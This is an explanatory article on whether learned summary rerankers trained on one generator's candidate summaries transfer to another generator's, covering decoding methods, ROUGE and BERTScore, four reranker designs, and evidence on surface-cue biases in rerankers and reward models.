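# Whether summary rerankers trained on one model's outputs work on another model's outputs

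## What a summary reranker does and what the transfer question asks

Automatic summarisation turns a long text into a short one that keeps its main content. Most current systems are abstractive, meaning that a neural language model writes the summary word by word instead of copying whole sentences from the document. Such a model can write many different summaries of one document, and the one it assigns the highest probability is often not the best. A summary reranker is a second learned model that reads the document and several candidate summaries and scores each candidate. The system then returns the candidate with the highest score. The model that writes the candidates is called the generator, and the candidates for one document are called the candidate pool.

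Researchers usually train a reranker on candidate summaries from a single generator. The reranker may learn what makes a summary good in general, or only what separates good from bad among that generator's outputs. Researchers can't tell which it learned until they test it on summaries from a different generator, because either kind of reranker could do well on the original one's.

### How a generator produces a pool

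A generator works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the document $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole summary $y$ is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

A decoding method produces a text from these probabilities. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) divides the common methods into deterministic ones, which search for a probable text, and stochastic ones, which draw a text at random.

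Beam search is the standard deterministic method. At each step it holds the $k$ most probable partial texts, extends each of them by every possible next token, and keeps the best $k$ of the results. It ends with $k$ complete texts. Normally the system returns the most probable one, the top beam, and throws the others away, so a pool of candidates comes at no extra cost. The trouble is that the candidates resemble each other. Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, observed that most of the finished texts descend from one strong partial text and differ only in small details near the end. Their alternative splits the beam into groups and extends the groups in a fixed order. Within group $g$, the search maximises

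$$\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{h<g} \Delta(y, Y^{h}),$$

where $Y^h$ is the set of partial texts in an earlier group and $\Delta$ measures how much $y$ differs from them. In the simplest version, $\Delta$ is a penalty on each token that earlier groups have already chosen at the same step. A larger $\lambda$ gives a more varied pool, up to the point where the penalty overpowers the model's probabilities and the texts become ungrammatical.

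The stochastic methods draw each token from the model's distribution after cutting off its tail, the tokens that are each very unlikely but together probable enough to occasionally derail a text. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens at every step. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. That set may hold a single token when the probability is concentrated and up to about a thousand when it is spread out.

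The top beam is not necessarily the best summary, because probability is a poor guide to quality among the most probable outputs. Wiher and colleagues recall that in machine translation the single most probable output is often the empty string. *SummaReranker* (Ravaut, Joty and Chen, 2022) gives another reason, which is that a generator is trained to predict each token from the correct preceding tokens but in use has only the tokens it has generated itself, so an early mistake carries over into everything after it. Left-to-right generation also has difficulty accounting for coherence and factual consistency, which are properties of the whole text. A reranker does not have that difficulty because it reads the finished summary.

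### ROUGE, BERTScore and the oracle score

Research on reranking relies on datasets in which each document comes with a human-written summary, the reference. The most common is CNN/DailyMail, with about 287,000 news articles for training and 11,490 for testing. Its articles average 767 words and its references 55. The quality of a candidate then means its similarity to the reference, and the usual measure is ROUGE, a family of scores that count shared words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. For sequences of $n$ words, recall and precision are

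$$R_n = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-word sequences}}{n\text{-word sequences in the reference}}, \qquad P_n = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-word sequences}}{n\text{-word sequences in the candidate}}.$$

ROUGE-L replaces the count of matches with the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Summarisation papers mostly report the harmonic mean of precision and recall, multiplied by 100.

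Word overlap misses paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give an example that they aimed at two translation metrics and that works as well against ROUGE. The reference is "people like foreign cars". The candidate "people like visiting places abroad" shares two of its four words, for a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.5. The candidate "consumers prefer imported cars" shares one, for a recall of 0.25, although it is the one that means the same. BERTScore compares vectors instead of words. A pretrained language model such as BERT turns each token into a vector that depends on the token's context. Each token of one text then goes with the most similar token of the other. With reference vectors $r_i$ and candidate vectors $c_j$, all of length one,

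$$R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_i \max_j r_i^{\top} c_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_j \max_i r_i^{\top} c_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

In practice the values fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version, $(R-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average score of randomly paired sentences. Scores also depend on the choice of language model. BERTScores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. For the default summaries of the generator BART on CNN/DailyMail, one of the papers below reports 64.67 and another 87.78.

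With a metric in hand, one can ask how much a perfect choice would bring. The oracle score is the average that results from always taking the candidate with the highest metric value in its pool. It requires the reference, so no working system can reach it except by luck, and Vijayakumar and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on what a varied pool can offer. Ravaut and colleagues computed it on CNN/DailyMail for PEGASUS, a summarisation model from 2020:

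| Decoding method | Candidates | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, top beam only | 1 | 44.23 | 21.48 | 41.21 | 87.39 |
| Beam search | 15 | 51.06 | 27.74 | 48.05 | 88.50 |
| Top-k sampling | 15 | 52.31 | 27.41 | 49.17 | 88.64 |
| Top-p sampling | 15 | 53.52 | 28.88 | 50.46 | 88.87 |
| Diverse beam search | 15 | 54.30 | 30.02 | 51.33 | 88.97 |
| All four methods together | 60 | 57.70 | 33.77 | 54.72 | 89.58 |

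The best of 15 diverse-beam candidates is thus about ten ROUGE-1 points better than the top beam. The best of all 60 is more than 13 points better, which according to Ravaut and colleagues is more than neural abstractive summarisation had gained in the preceding five years. A reranker surely can't achieve all of this gain, because among 15 equally good summaries, one will happen to share more words with the reference, and a reranker can't tell which from the document.

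Liu and Liu (2021), in *SimCLS*, measure how much a real reranker improves summaries. They used BART, another summarisation model of the same generation, to generate 16 candidates per article with diverse beam search. The worst candidate in each pool averaged 33.17 ROUGE-1, and the best, which an oracle would pick, averaged 54.36. BART's default output scored 44.39, only slightly above the 43.98 from picking a candidate at random. Their reranker reached 46.67, a little under a quarter of the way from the default to the oracle. On XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the same method with PEGASUS candidates raised ROUGE-1 only from 47.10 to 47.61, while the oracle scored 52.45. Liu and Liu attribute the smaller gain to the short summaries, which leave less room for the candidates to differ in meaning.

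Some evidence suggests that the gains are more than an artefact of ROUGE. Ravaut and colleagues showed three raters the top beam-search summary and the reranker's choice for 50 documents from each of three datasets. On average, the raters picked the reranker's choice as more faithful more often than the top beam-search summary. They could also declare a tie, and 50 documents per dataset is a small sample.

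### How four rerankers learn to choose

The four rerankers most relevant here get their labels in the same way, without human ratings. A generator produces several candidate summaries for each training document, and a program scores each candidate against the reference summary, usually with ROUGE. The reranker is then trained to reproduce the resulting preferences using only the document and the candidates. Below, $D$ is the document and $C_1, \dots, C_m$ are its candidates, ordered from highest to lowest ROUGE score.

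Liu, Dou and Liu (2021), in *RefSum*, proposed the earliest of the four, Refactor. It minimises a margin ranking loss,

$$L = \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \max\bigl(0,\; f(D, C_j) - f(D, C_i) + (j-i)\lambda\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the reranker's score and $\lambda$ is 0.01. A pair of candidates adds nothing to the loss if the better one outscores the worse one by a margin, and the margin grows with the distance between their ranks. Neighbours in the order must differ by 0.01, and the first and fifth candidates by 0.04. The score itself is BERTScore's matching procedure with the source document in the place of the reference. Learned weights decide how much each token of the document counts. Refactor trains in two steps. It learns first from artificial candidates, typically combinations of the document's own sentences, and then from the summaries of an actual generator.

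SimCLS keeps this loss and adds a term that involves the reference summary $S^{*}$:

$$L_{\text{SimCLS}} = \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; f(D, C_i) - f(D, S^{*})\bigr) + L.$$

The new term penalises the reranker whenever it scores a candidate above the human-written summary. The architecture is simpler than Refactor's. RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, encodes the document and the candidate separately, and the score is the cosine similarity between the vectors of their first tokens. Each vector must therefore contain all the information from its text that affects the score.

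SummaReranker drops the ranking and treats the problem as classification. The best candidate in the pool gets the label $y_i = 1$ and the others get 0, and the reranker outputs a probability $p(C_i)$ that a candidate is the best one. The loss is the binary cross-entropy

$$L = -y_i \log p(C_i) - (1-y_i)\log\bigl(1 - p(C_i)\bigr).$$

SummaReranker takes a single sequence as input, with the document first and the candidate summary after a separator, so RoBERTa's attention layers can connect each word of the summary to the passage that supports it. The sequence can hold at most 512 tokens, so with articles that average 767 words, the reranker often receives only the first part of the document. Ravaut and colleagues found it was enough to train on the best and worst candidates from a pool of up to 60 per document. SummaReranker can also learn several metrics at once, with one output for each,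 and it then selects the candidate with the highest sum of probabilities.

In all three systems a candidate gets its score without reference to its rivals. Jiang, Lin and Ren (2022), in *PairReranker*, argue that candidates from one generator are so alike that a model has to see them side by side to notice what sets them apart. PairReranker therefore reads the document and two candidates, $C_i$ and $C_j$, in one sequence and produces a score for each, $s_i$ and $s_j$. If $C_i$ is the better one by the metric, the loss is

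$$L = -\log \sigma(s_i) - \log\bigl(1 - \sigma(s_j)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. (The paper prints $\log\sigma(s_j)$ in the second term. That would push both scores up together, and it is presumably a slip, since the text describes a binary classification.) Training again takes the best and the worst candidate of each pool, in random order. To choose a summary, the system goes through the shuffled pool once, compares the current favourite with the next candidate, and keeps the winner. A pool of 30 needs 29 such comparisons, while a full tournament would need 435. On PEGASUS candidates for CNN/DailyMail the result was 47.29 ROUGE-1, against 47.16 for SummaReranker, so the choice of architecture seems to make little difference to ROUGE on this dataset.

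All four rerankers learn from labels that are relative to a pool of candidate summaries, and this matters more for transfer than their differences do. SummaReranker's positive example is the best summary PEGASUS produced for an article, even if that summary is poor. Refactor's loss stays the same if every score in a pool rises by the same amount. Only SimCLS includes a text from outside the pool in its loss, and that text is written by a human. None of these objectives requires the reranker to judge another model's summaries correctly.

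### The transfer question

Take two generators, A and B, and one collection of documents. Train a reranker $f_A$ on pools that A wrote for the training documents, with labels from a metric $\mu$. Then let B write a pool $\mathcal{C}_B(D)$ for each test document, and return

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \,\in\, \mathcal{C}_B(D)} f_A(D, c).$$

The transfer question is how well $\hat{c}$ scores on the same metric $\mu$ compared with two other summaries from the same pool: the one B would return by default, and the one chosen by $f_B$, a reranker with the same design and training recipe but trained on B's own pools. A is the training generator, B is the test generator, and $f_B$ is the own-generator reranker. The task, document source and decoding method stay fixed. The comparison with $f_B$ is necessary because pools differ in how much a reranker can improve on the default summary. A gain of half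 a point would be disappointing on CNN/DailyMail, but it is about what SimCLS achieved on XSum when trained and tested on the same generator.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, make the same separation for models that compare two answers to a question. They describe the input as a draw from $\mathcal{Q} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{R}$, where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the distribution of questions and $\mathcal{R}$ is the distribution of responses. Either distribution can shift without the other. For example, an old generator may receive new questions. In cross-generator transfer, only $\mathcal{R}$ shifts, because a new generator answers the old questions.

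Transfer to a new dataset is different because it changes $\mathcal{Q}$ and usually $\mathcal{R}$ as well. If a reranker does well on CNN/DailyMail and badly on XSum, the cause could be the BBC's articles, the one-sentence format or the candidates, and we couldn't tell which from the result alone. Some claims of generality in this literature involve neither kind of transfer. For example, Jiang and colleagues report "task generalization" to translation, but they trained a new reranker for it.

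Changing the quality metric is another separate change, since the documents and candidates stay the same. SimCLS learned from ROUGE labels, but it also raised the BERTScore of BART's summaries from 64.67 to 66.14. When trained for ROUGE on PEGASUS candidates, SummaReranker reached 47.16 ROUGE-1 and a BERTScore of 87.74. When trained for BERTScore and BARTScore, another model-based metric, it reached only 45.00 ROUGE-1 and a slightly lower BERTScore of 87.56. Skill at one metric therefore carries over to others to some degree, which is unsurprising because ROUGE-1 and BERTScore correlate at 0.86 on PEGASUS's summaries. These results provide little evidence about how a reranker performs on another model's summaries.

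Two terms in the literature can cause confusion. Ravaut and colleagues use "transfer setup" to mean applying a reranker to a generator trained on the full training set, after training the reranker on outputs from copies of that generator trained on half the data. The training and test candidates may differ in quality, but they come from models of the same design. Liu and colleagues use "stacking" to mean choosing among the outputs of several different systems. A reranker can then improve results simply by recognising outputs from the system that usually does better. This does not help in $\mathcal{C}_B(D)$, where all the candidates come from the same model.

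Transfer matters in practice because generators change faster than anyone would like to retrain the rerankers that depend on them. Training SummaReranker took a manageable four days on a single consumer graphics card, but its training data consisted of up to 60 summaries for each of 287,113 articles, some 17 million texts. A strict update would require a new set from each new generator, which soon becomes expensive if the generator is a commercial model behind a paid interface. Jiang and colleagues ran their finished rerankers on candidates from OpenAI's GPT-3 without retraining, and they limited even this test to 1,000 documents per dataset, partly because of the cost. A reranker that transfers makes this work unnecessary, but one that does not may choose worse summaries with no outward sign of the change.

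### Other scorers with the same problem

Summary rerankers are one kind of learned evaluator, which is a model trained to score the outputs of models. Recent research on what happens when the generator changes has mostly been about other kinds of evaluator.

A reward model assigns a number $r(x, y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In the usual formulation, which *ToolRM* (2025) sets out, the model learns from pairs of responses by treating $\sigma(r(x, y_+) - r(x, y_-))$ as the probability that the preferred response $y_+$ beats the other response $y_-$. Developers use reward models to guide the further training of language models. They often build the pairs by a method that *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) calls Best-of-N sampling, which pairs the best of $N$ responses with either a random one or the worst. This is similar to how SummaReranker and PairReranker are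 trained.

A fine-tuned judge is a language model that reads a question and two responses and writes which response is better, often after an explanation. Singh and colleagues call a judge "future-proof" if it was trained on older models' responses and still judges newer models' responses accurately, and "backward-compatible" if the same holds in the other direction.

A verifier estimates whether a solution, typically to a math or programming problem, is correct, so that a system can sample many solutions and return the most promising one. Its training labels can come from checking final answers or running tests, which makes them more reliable than ROUGE scores, but the solutions it learns from still come from particular generators.

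## What a reranker can learn that holds for only one generator

Some features of a summary predict higher quality among one generator's candidates but are unrelated to quality, or predict lower quality, among another's. These generator-specific cues can change the reranker's choice only if they vary between candidates.

### Why only differences within the pool matter

A reranker has to order the candidates for one document at a time. Suppose its score is a sum,

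$$f(D, c) = a(D, G) + b(D, c),$$

where $G$ is the generator, $a$ covers the features that all of $G$'s candidates for $D$ share, and $b$ covers the features in which they differ. Adding the same number to every score leaves the order unchanged, so the candidate with the highest $f$ is also the one with the highest $b$. If a summariser opens every summary with the same phrase, a reranker may penalise the phrase heavily and still choose the same summary.

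Generators do have fingerprints of this kind. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) examines texts that GPT, Gemini and Claude models wrote in low-resource languages such as Bemba and Aymara. It averages each text's five highest character-overlap scores with other texts, either from the same model or from a different one. Texts from the same model resembled each other more, even when their topics differed.

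Training does little to make a reranker learn a fingerprint. The labels are relative to one pool, so a feature that all its candidates share doesn't help predict which is better. In Refactor's margin loss, $a(D, G)$ cancels out. SimCLS is a partial exception, because it can lower the reference term of its loss by recognising machine-written text, but this should reduce the scores of all the candidates in a pool by about the same amount.

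The argument is exact only when the score is a sum, and a neural network's score doesn't have to be one. For instance, a reranker trained only on summaries with A's fingerprint could weigh length differently when it scores summaries with B's.

When a pool mixes outputs from several generators, $a$ differs between candidates and can by itself determine which one the reranker picks. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) argues that reference-free metrics favour outputs from models similar to their own underlying models and disfavour human-written text. Its experiments cover one translation dataset and two summarisation datasets.

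Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for a similar effect in five reward models. They measured how typical a response $y$ is of a language model $m$ with

$$\Delta s_m(x, y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x),$$

where $s_m$ is the log-probability that $m$ assigns to the response, divided by the response's length in bytes. A positive value means that the response is more predictable for $m$ than for most of the other models. They used ten language models and 4,800 responses from a collection to which 24 models had contributed. The correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with individual language models. By squaring these, Fein and colleagues estimate that one model's style can account for 4 to 16% of the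 variance in how a reward model ranks responses. Some of this may be legitimate, since a model whose style goes with high rewards may also write better answers. In any case the correlations run across prompts and generators, so they show what could happen in a mixed pool and tell us little about a pool from a single summariser.

### A worked example with length

Take a dataset whose references are all 60 words long. Generator A writes candidates of 40, 50 and 60 words, and generator B writes candidates of 60, 80 and 100. Assume that half of a candidate's first 60 words match the reference and that any later words add no matches, as might happen when a summary runs on into minor details. For a candidate of $c$ words, a reference of $r$ words and $m$ matches, ROUGE-1 simplifies to $200m/(c+r)$, which gives:

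| Generator | Words in candidate | Matching words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 40.0 |
| A | 50 | 25 | 45.5 |
| A | 60 | 30 | 50.0 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 50.0 |
| B | 80 | 30 | 42.9 |
| B | 100 | 30 | 37.5 |

A reranker trained on A's pools can learn "longer is better", a rule that always picks the best candidate in those pools. On B's pools, the same rule always picks the worst candidate, which scores 37.5, compared with an average of 43.5 for a random choice. Similarly, a reranker trained on B's pools can learn "shorter is better" and then wrongly pick A's 40-word candidate.

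The reranker could instead have learned "closest to 60 words is best", which transfers perfectly. Both rules rank A's candidates the same way, so no test on A's summaries can distinguish them, however many new documents it includes. That requires candidates longer than 60 words, either from another generator or from deliberate edits.

Something like this reversal occurs in real data. In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned PRIMERA, a summariser for long documents, to give higher probability to the better of several candidate summaries. They trained the summariser itself rather than a separate reranker, using the same kind of margin loss as Refactor, and varied which four candidates it saw for each document. On hospital records, where PRIMERA's summaries averaged 119 tokens and the references 416, training on the four longest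 candidates improved relevance (a combination of ROUGE and BERTScore) by 0.255 standard deviations, and training on the four shortest improved it by 0.181. On biomedical articles, where PRIMERA's summaries averaged 230 tokens and the references 205, the shortest candidates improved relevance by 0.033 and the longest by 0.017. The biomedical difference is tiny, and the two results come from different datasets with the same summariser design. But Adams and colleagues explain the reversal by whether the generated summaries are shorter or longer than the references, and that explanation would apply equally to two summarisers on one dataset.

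Reward models also differ in whether they favour long or short answers. Fein and colleagues gave five models correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, and lengthened the correct answers from about 171 to 477 words without making them wrong. An older model based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, did not distinguish correct from incorrect answers at normal length, but preferred the correct ones once they were lengthened. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was lengthened. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. Whether a model favours long or short answers thus seems to depend on its training data, which for a summary reranker means one generator's pools.

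### Other candidate cues

Copying from the source is a likely example of a cue that holds for only one generator, because summarisers differ widely in how much they copy. Adams and colleagues measured the average squared length of the passages that a summary copies word for word. On the same biomedical articles, it was 12.90 for the summariser PRIMERA, 8.39 for another summariser, LongT5, and 5.78 for the human-written abstracts. If a summariser copies too much, its candidates that copy less may well be closer to the reference, and the reverse may hold for a summariser that copies too little.

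Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, tested whether learned scorers rely on copying. They took two metrics of faithfulness, meaning whether a summary agrees with its source, and compared them with human ratings of 16 summarisation systems on CNN/DailyMail. FactCC correlated at 0.36 with the human ratings and at 0.59 with copying. DAE correlated at 0.38 with the ratings and at 0.76 with copying. They then checked how often each metric identified the more faithful of two systems:

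| Scorer | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of copying alone | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |

How much a system copies is a good guide across all 16 systems, but not among those that copy little, where the amount hardly varies. The learned metrics did worse than chance on those same systems. These results come from ranking whole systems rather than candidates in one pool, and neither metric was trained on just one summariser's outputs. Still, they clearly show that a cue can hold for one group of generators and fail for another.

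Generators also make different mistakes. In another test by Adams and colleagues, chemists marked errors in abstracts that versions of PRIMERA had written for 25 papers. The original version averaged 2.00 errors that distorted the source, such as confusing the molecules ATP and GTP, and 1.24 that added unsupported material. After fine-tuning for relevance, the averages were 1.67 and 1.43. The sample is small, but further training of a single model may be enough to change its mix of errors. A reranker that has learned to spot swapped names will help less with a generator that mostly adds unsupported material.

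Fluency is a useful cue when the generator is weak. Durmus and colleagues imagine a dialogue test in which every response is either professionally written or ungrammatical nonsense, so a simple grammar checker would do very well. A reranker can succeed in the same way if the worst candidates in its training pools are garbled or repetitive. When a better generator writes only grammatical candidates, fluency no longer helps to rank them. This is less harmful than the length example, because the reranker chooses more nearly at random but does not favour the worst candidate.

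The range of quality among candidates can also be specific to one generator. In Liu and Liu's experiments, the average gap between the worst and best candidates was 21 ROUGE-1 points for BART on CNN/DailyMail and 11 for PEGASUS on XSum. The datasets differ as well as the generators, so the comparison shows only how much the range can vary. A reranker that has learned from large differences may not recognise small ones. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to tell poor answers from even poorer ones, then tested them on pairs of better answers. The general-instruction version of this shift is one of 15 in their benchmark, which they selected partly because ordinary fine-tuning did not generalise well across them.

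Position in the beam is a different sort of cue, since it is not in the text at all. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Decoding Algorithm for Length-Control Summarization Based on Directed Acyclic Transformers*, deliberately gave it to their reranker. Their summariser writes headlines of a set length, and its beam search returns $K$ candidates ordered by probability. RoBERTa turns each word of each candidate into a vector. The reranker then adds a learned vector for the candidate's rank,

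$$h'_{k,t} = h_{k,t} + e_k,$$

where $h_{k,t}$ is the vector for word $t$ of the $k$th candidate and $e_k$ is the same for every word in it. A further layer compares the candidates with each other and with the source, and a softmax over the $K$ positions selects one. The training label is the candidate that shares the most words with the reference.

The vector $e_1$ can therefore encode how far to trust this particular summariser's top-ranked candidate. With ten candidates, the sum of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 87.68 with the rank vectors and 87.08 without them, while the summariser without any reranker scored 87.15. The differences are small, but in this configuration reranking gave no benefit without the beam order.

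Another generator's first choice may deserve more or less trust. The fine-tuning that Adams and colleagues used trains a summariser to give better summaries higher probability, so even for a single model, first rank should be a better sign of quality after that training than before. Sampled candidates have no beam rank. Huang and colleagues applied their system to a second dataset, DUC2004, without retraining, and the reranker raised the summed ROUGE from 66.10 to 67.62. But the candidates came from the same summariser, so this tested the reranker on new documents, not on a new generator.

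### Evidence that learned scorers use surface cues

Most of the direct evidence comes from reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, paragraph breaks, word overlap, exclamation marks and bold text as features that can bias reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests such features by rewriting a response to exaggerate one feature while preserving the rest of its content, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. Across all the features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of comparisons.

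Predictability is a less visible cue. A text has low perplexity for a language model if the model assigns high probability to its tokens on average. Clymer and colleagues found that reward models tend to give low-perplexity responses higher scores. They built 69 pairs of datasets, trained a reward model from the language model LLaMA-30B on the first dataset of each pair, and tested it on the second. Some pairs changed the task, for example from Python programming to American history. Others tested for a particular mistake, such as scoring a disobedient answer higher when the prompt offers $100 for disobeying.

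They compared the results with a rule that needs no training and picks the response with the lower perplexity. The reward models tended to do well where the rule did well, with a correlation of 0.7 across the 69 shifts. Although the reward models were trained to recognise good answers, they agreed with the rule on 70% of test examples and chose the correct response on only 66%.

Clymer and colleagues doubt that the reward models had learned to use perplexity itself. If they had, the models whose training data most rewarded relying on perplexity should have made the resulting mistakes most often, but that relationship was weak ($r = 0.2$). They suggest instead that a pretrained model more readily learns features that were common in its pretraining text, which also tend to make a response predictable, though they describe their evidence for this as weak. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal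 and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports a related result from the scores that ten reward models gave to single tokens as answers. More frequent English words scored higher in all ten models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing, and in seven of them even when it asked for the "worst".

Neither experiment swapped one generator for another on the same inputs. But rerankers also start from pretrained language models, so they may have the same bias towards predictable text. If so, they would favour the more predictable candidates from any generator, whether or not those are its better summaries.

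How strongly a scorer depends on wording also depends on how it computes its score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare two designs,

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x, y) = u^{\top} h_{x,y}, \qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The explicit model applies a learned vector $u$ to $h_{x,y}$, the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. The implicit model uses the response's probability after training, $\pi_\theta$, relative to its probability before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, scaled by a constant $\beta$. Both can be trained from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss, but earlier studies found that implicit models tend to rank unseen responses less accurately.

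Razin and colleagues use a mathematical construction and an experiment to disprove one proposed explanation, that an implicit model has a harder job because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. In the experiment, they trained both types of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a graph that visit every point once. The implicit models could not generate a single correct cycle, but they recognised correct cycles on test graphs with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models.

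Their own explanation starts from one training step. Hold the internal representations fixed and train on a pair in which $y^{+}$ is the preferred response to $x$ and $y^{-}$ the rejected one. For another prompt $\bar{x}$ and response $\bar{y}$, the explicit reward changes by

$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \eta g \,\bigl\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y^{+}} - h_{x,y^{-}} \bigr\rangle,$$

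where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number. The reward rises if the new response's representation is more closely aligned with the preferred response than with the rejected one, whatever words it uses. For the implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from $\bar{y}$ and one from a training response. The coefficient that links $\bar{y}$ to the preferred response is positive where the two tokens are identical, but it can be negative where they differ, especially if each would have been likely in the other's place. A step that raises the reward of a good response can therefore lower the reward of its paraphrase.

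In a simplified case with one-token responses and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model stays at exactly 50% accuracy on tokens it has not seen in training. An explicit model can do better if the representations are well organised. The researchers also trained both types to prefer statements of agreement over disagreement, using four handwritten responses of each kind. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models were always right and the implicit models were right about 2% of the time.

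More realistic tests used six language models of one to eight billion parameters. The average accuracies were:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
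| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit design is not always better, since the implicit models did better when the task changed from chat to mathematics and code. A change of summariser is probably closer to the paraphrase test, because two summarisers given the same article will express much of the same content in different words. That is mildly encouraging for Refactor, SimCLS, SummaReranker and PairReranker, which compute their scores from internal representations. But even the explicit models lost nearly nine points on paraphrased and translated chat responses. A summariser that ranks candidates by its own probabilities, as the fine-tuned PRIMERA does, is closer to the implicit design.

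### Why a reranker might transfer anyway

There is a good theoretical reason to expect transfer when the labels measure overlap with a reference. The label $\mu(c, S^{*})$ depends only on the candidate and the reference, not on the generator. Human writers could have summarised the same document in various ways. Averaged over those possible references, the expected label is

$$q(D, c) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(c, S^{*}) \mid D\bigr].$$

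As long as the generator has not seen the reference, $q$ is the same function for a summary from A, from B or from a person, so a reranker that learned $q$ would need no retraining for a new generator. It would have to learn the style of the references, such as their length, how much they copy from the article and which parts of it they cover. This style stays the same when only the generator changes.

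Liu and Liu provide some evidence that a reranker can learn patterns specific to one generator. They matched each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the article, then measured how much the system's summaries and the references drew on the same article sentences. The F-score for this overlap was 37.18 for BART's default summaries and 40.12 for the reranker's choices. The F-score for naming the same people, places and other entities as the reference rose from 48.22 to 50.27. In articles of more than 30 sentences, BART concentrated on the opening more than the references did, and the reranker reduced this bias.

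However, the reranker may have produced this result by learning to prefer later material in general, as the reranker in the length example learned to prefer longer summaries. BART takes too much from the opening of the article, so the candidates in its pools that use more of the later material will tend to be better. The same preference would lead to worse choices with a summariser that already covers the article in the same proportions as the references. Liu and Liu ran this analysis only on BART's candidates, for which both explanations predict the same improvement.

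Which of the two a reranker learns depends heavily on the range of its training candidates. In the length example, $q$ is highest at 60 words, but A's pools contain only summaries up to that length, where $q$ rises with length. If A also wrote summaries of 80 and 100 words, "longer is better" would fail during training, and the reranker would have to learn something closer to the length of the references.

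## Producing training candidates that resemble test candidates

A reranker can learn one quality function that holds for every generator only if the generators have not seen the references. Generators have usually seen the references in a standard training set, because developers fine-tune pretrained models such as BART or PEGASUS on its documents and references. Researchers also need documents with references to train the reranker, and the same training set is the obvious source. The generator has already learned from these references, so it summarises the documents better than it would summarise new ones. A reranker trained on these summaries therefore faces a shift at test time even if the generator stays the same. A test of transfer between generators has to remove this shift first to isolate the effect of the new generator.

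### Summaries of seen and unseen documents

Liu and colleagues named the problem the "train-test distribution gap" in their work on Refactor. They sampled equal numbers of XSum documents from the training and test sets and plotted the distribution of ROUGE-1 scores for the documents' candidate summaries. The plot shows a gap between the two sets, but they give no averages, so its size is hard to judge.

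Jiang and colleagues report that training PairReranker on candidates from documents the generator had already seen led to "fairly bad performance", because those candidates were better than the ones it would rank in testing. They don't give any scores for this either. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023), a later version of the same work, repeats the remark without adding scores.

Because the labels are relative to a pool, a uniform improvement in the training candidates would not change them. The harm from better training candidates must therefore come from a change in which features separate good candidates from bad ones. One plausible feature is a detail that the article does not contain. In XSum, about 34% of the words in the references do not appear in the article, according to *Towards Summary Candidates Fusion* (Ravaut, Joty and Chen, 2022). Suppose that a reference gives a politician's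 first name and the article gives only the surname. A generator trained on this reference may reproduce the first name, and the candidate that contains it may well be the best in the pool. For a new article, the same generator would have to guess the name, so a reranker that had learned to reward such details would be rewarding guesses. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how a reranker could learn a cue that is specific to one generator and still fails on that generator's summaries of other documents.

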